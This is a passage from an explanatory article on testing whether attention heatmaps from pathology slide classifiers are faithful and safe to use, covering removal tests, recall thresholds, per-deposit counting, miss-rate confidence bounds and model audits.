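A pathologist who finds cancer under a red area has confirmed the diagnosis, but can conclude that the classifier relied on that cancer only if the heatmap is faithful.

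Developers need to run removal tests on many positive slides and report the results separately for large and small tumours. They should report how often removing the highlighted tissue turns the classifier's answer negative, and how often removing the same amount of other tissue does. They should also plant shortcuts in slides of each class, including normal ones.

A heatmap method that does well on average can still be wrong about a particular slide. With basic attention pooling, the software could run a removal test on every slide, because the test needs only one more prediction from the existing patch vectors. If the probability of tumour fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 without the red area, the pathologist would know that the area wasn't necessary for the prediction. A reader study would also be needed to find out whether pathologists find this helpful.

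A pathologist usually can't confirm a predicted mutation or survival time from the highlighted tissue. In those cases the heatmap offers no independent check, and the prediction must be validated against genetic tests or patients' outcomes.

### Clearing unlit tissue as tumour-free

The most demanding use is to treat tissue the heatmap doesn't highlight as free of tumour, so that the pathologist can skip it. The important error in this use is missed tumour, which precision can't measure.

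Recall measures how much tumour a heatmap misses, but only at a stated threshold. On the invented 1,000-patch slide used earlier to compare measures of agreement, highlighting the hottest 120 patches leaves 880 unhighlighted, 10 of which contain tumour. Highlighting the hottest 400 leaves 600 unhighlighted, none of which contain tumour. The second threshold gives much lower precision (0.25 against 0.75) but is safer here. An AUC wouldn't show this difference because it doesn't use a threshold.

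The threshold must also mean the same thing on every slide. A threshold on colours or attention weights doesn't, because both are relative to the rest of the slide, so a large metastasis can make a small deposit elsewhere look colder. For basic attention pooling, a fixed threshold on the raw attention score, like the one Hashimoto and colleagues used, avoids this problem. Developers should choose the threshold on one set of slides and measure recall on another, because tuning it to the test slides would overstate recall.

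Studies that test heatmaps should count tumour deposits as well as patches. Suppose a test set has 50 large deposits of 1,000 patches each and 50 small ones of 10 patches each. Heatmaps that highlight every large deposit and no small ones would mark 99% of the tumour patches but only half of the deposits.

Proving that misses are rare takes many small tumours. If a heatmap misses none of $n$ independent deposits, the highest miss rate $u$ still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is given by

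$$(1-u)^n = 0.05.$$

The CAMELYON16 test set has 27 slides on which the largest deposit is a micrometastasis. Even if a heatmap highlighted the deposit on all 27, its true miss rate could be as high as 10.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% at the same confidence would take 299 such slides with no misses, and the whole dataset has only 77.

Pathologists using Paige Prostate or Galen Second Read are not asked to skip tissue that the software does not highlight. Skipping it would also conflict with the eCFR rule, which requires the label to call for a complete evaluation. For software that predicts molecular test results, Aldea and colleagues similarly say that laboratories should always confirm a negative prediction with the standard test, unless the software has proved at least as good.

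### Auditing a model during development

Developers need much less evidence to use a heatmap than clinical use requires, because they can test any suspicion it raises, like the one about the fat on slide test_066, before the model is used on patients. At this early stage, Innani and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to look for implausible regions and recording the kinds of slide on which the model fails. They don't require measurements of faithfulness.

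As the blue squares showed, a reassuring heatmap isn't enough, so an audit needs removal tests and slides from every class. It should also include slides from other hospitals, because ordinary validation on them can expose problems without any explanation of the classifier's predictions. Paige Prostate raised false alarms on 3.3% of benign slides from the laboratory that supplied its training data and 8.1% of those from elsewhere. The FDA summary in Innolitics attributes the false alarms to blur, pen marks and other artefacts.

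Developers have to repeat the audit when they retrain the model. Aldea and colleagues recommend comparing any updated biomarker with its previous version to confirm that performance has improved. Developers need to compare the heatmaps separately, because attention can shift during training even when slide-level results hardly change.
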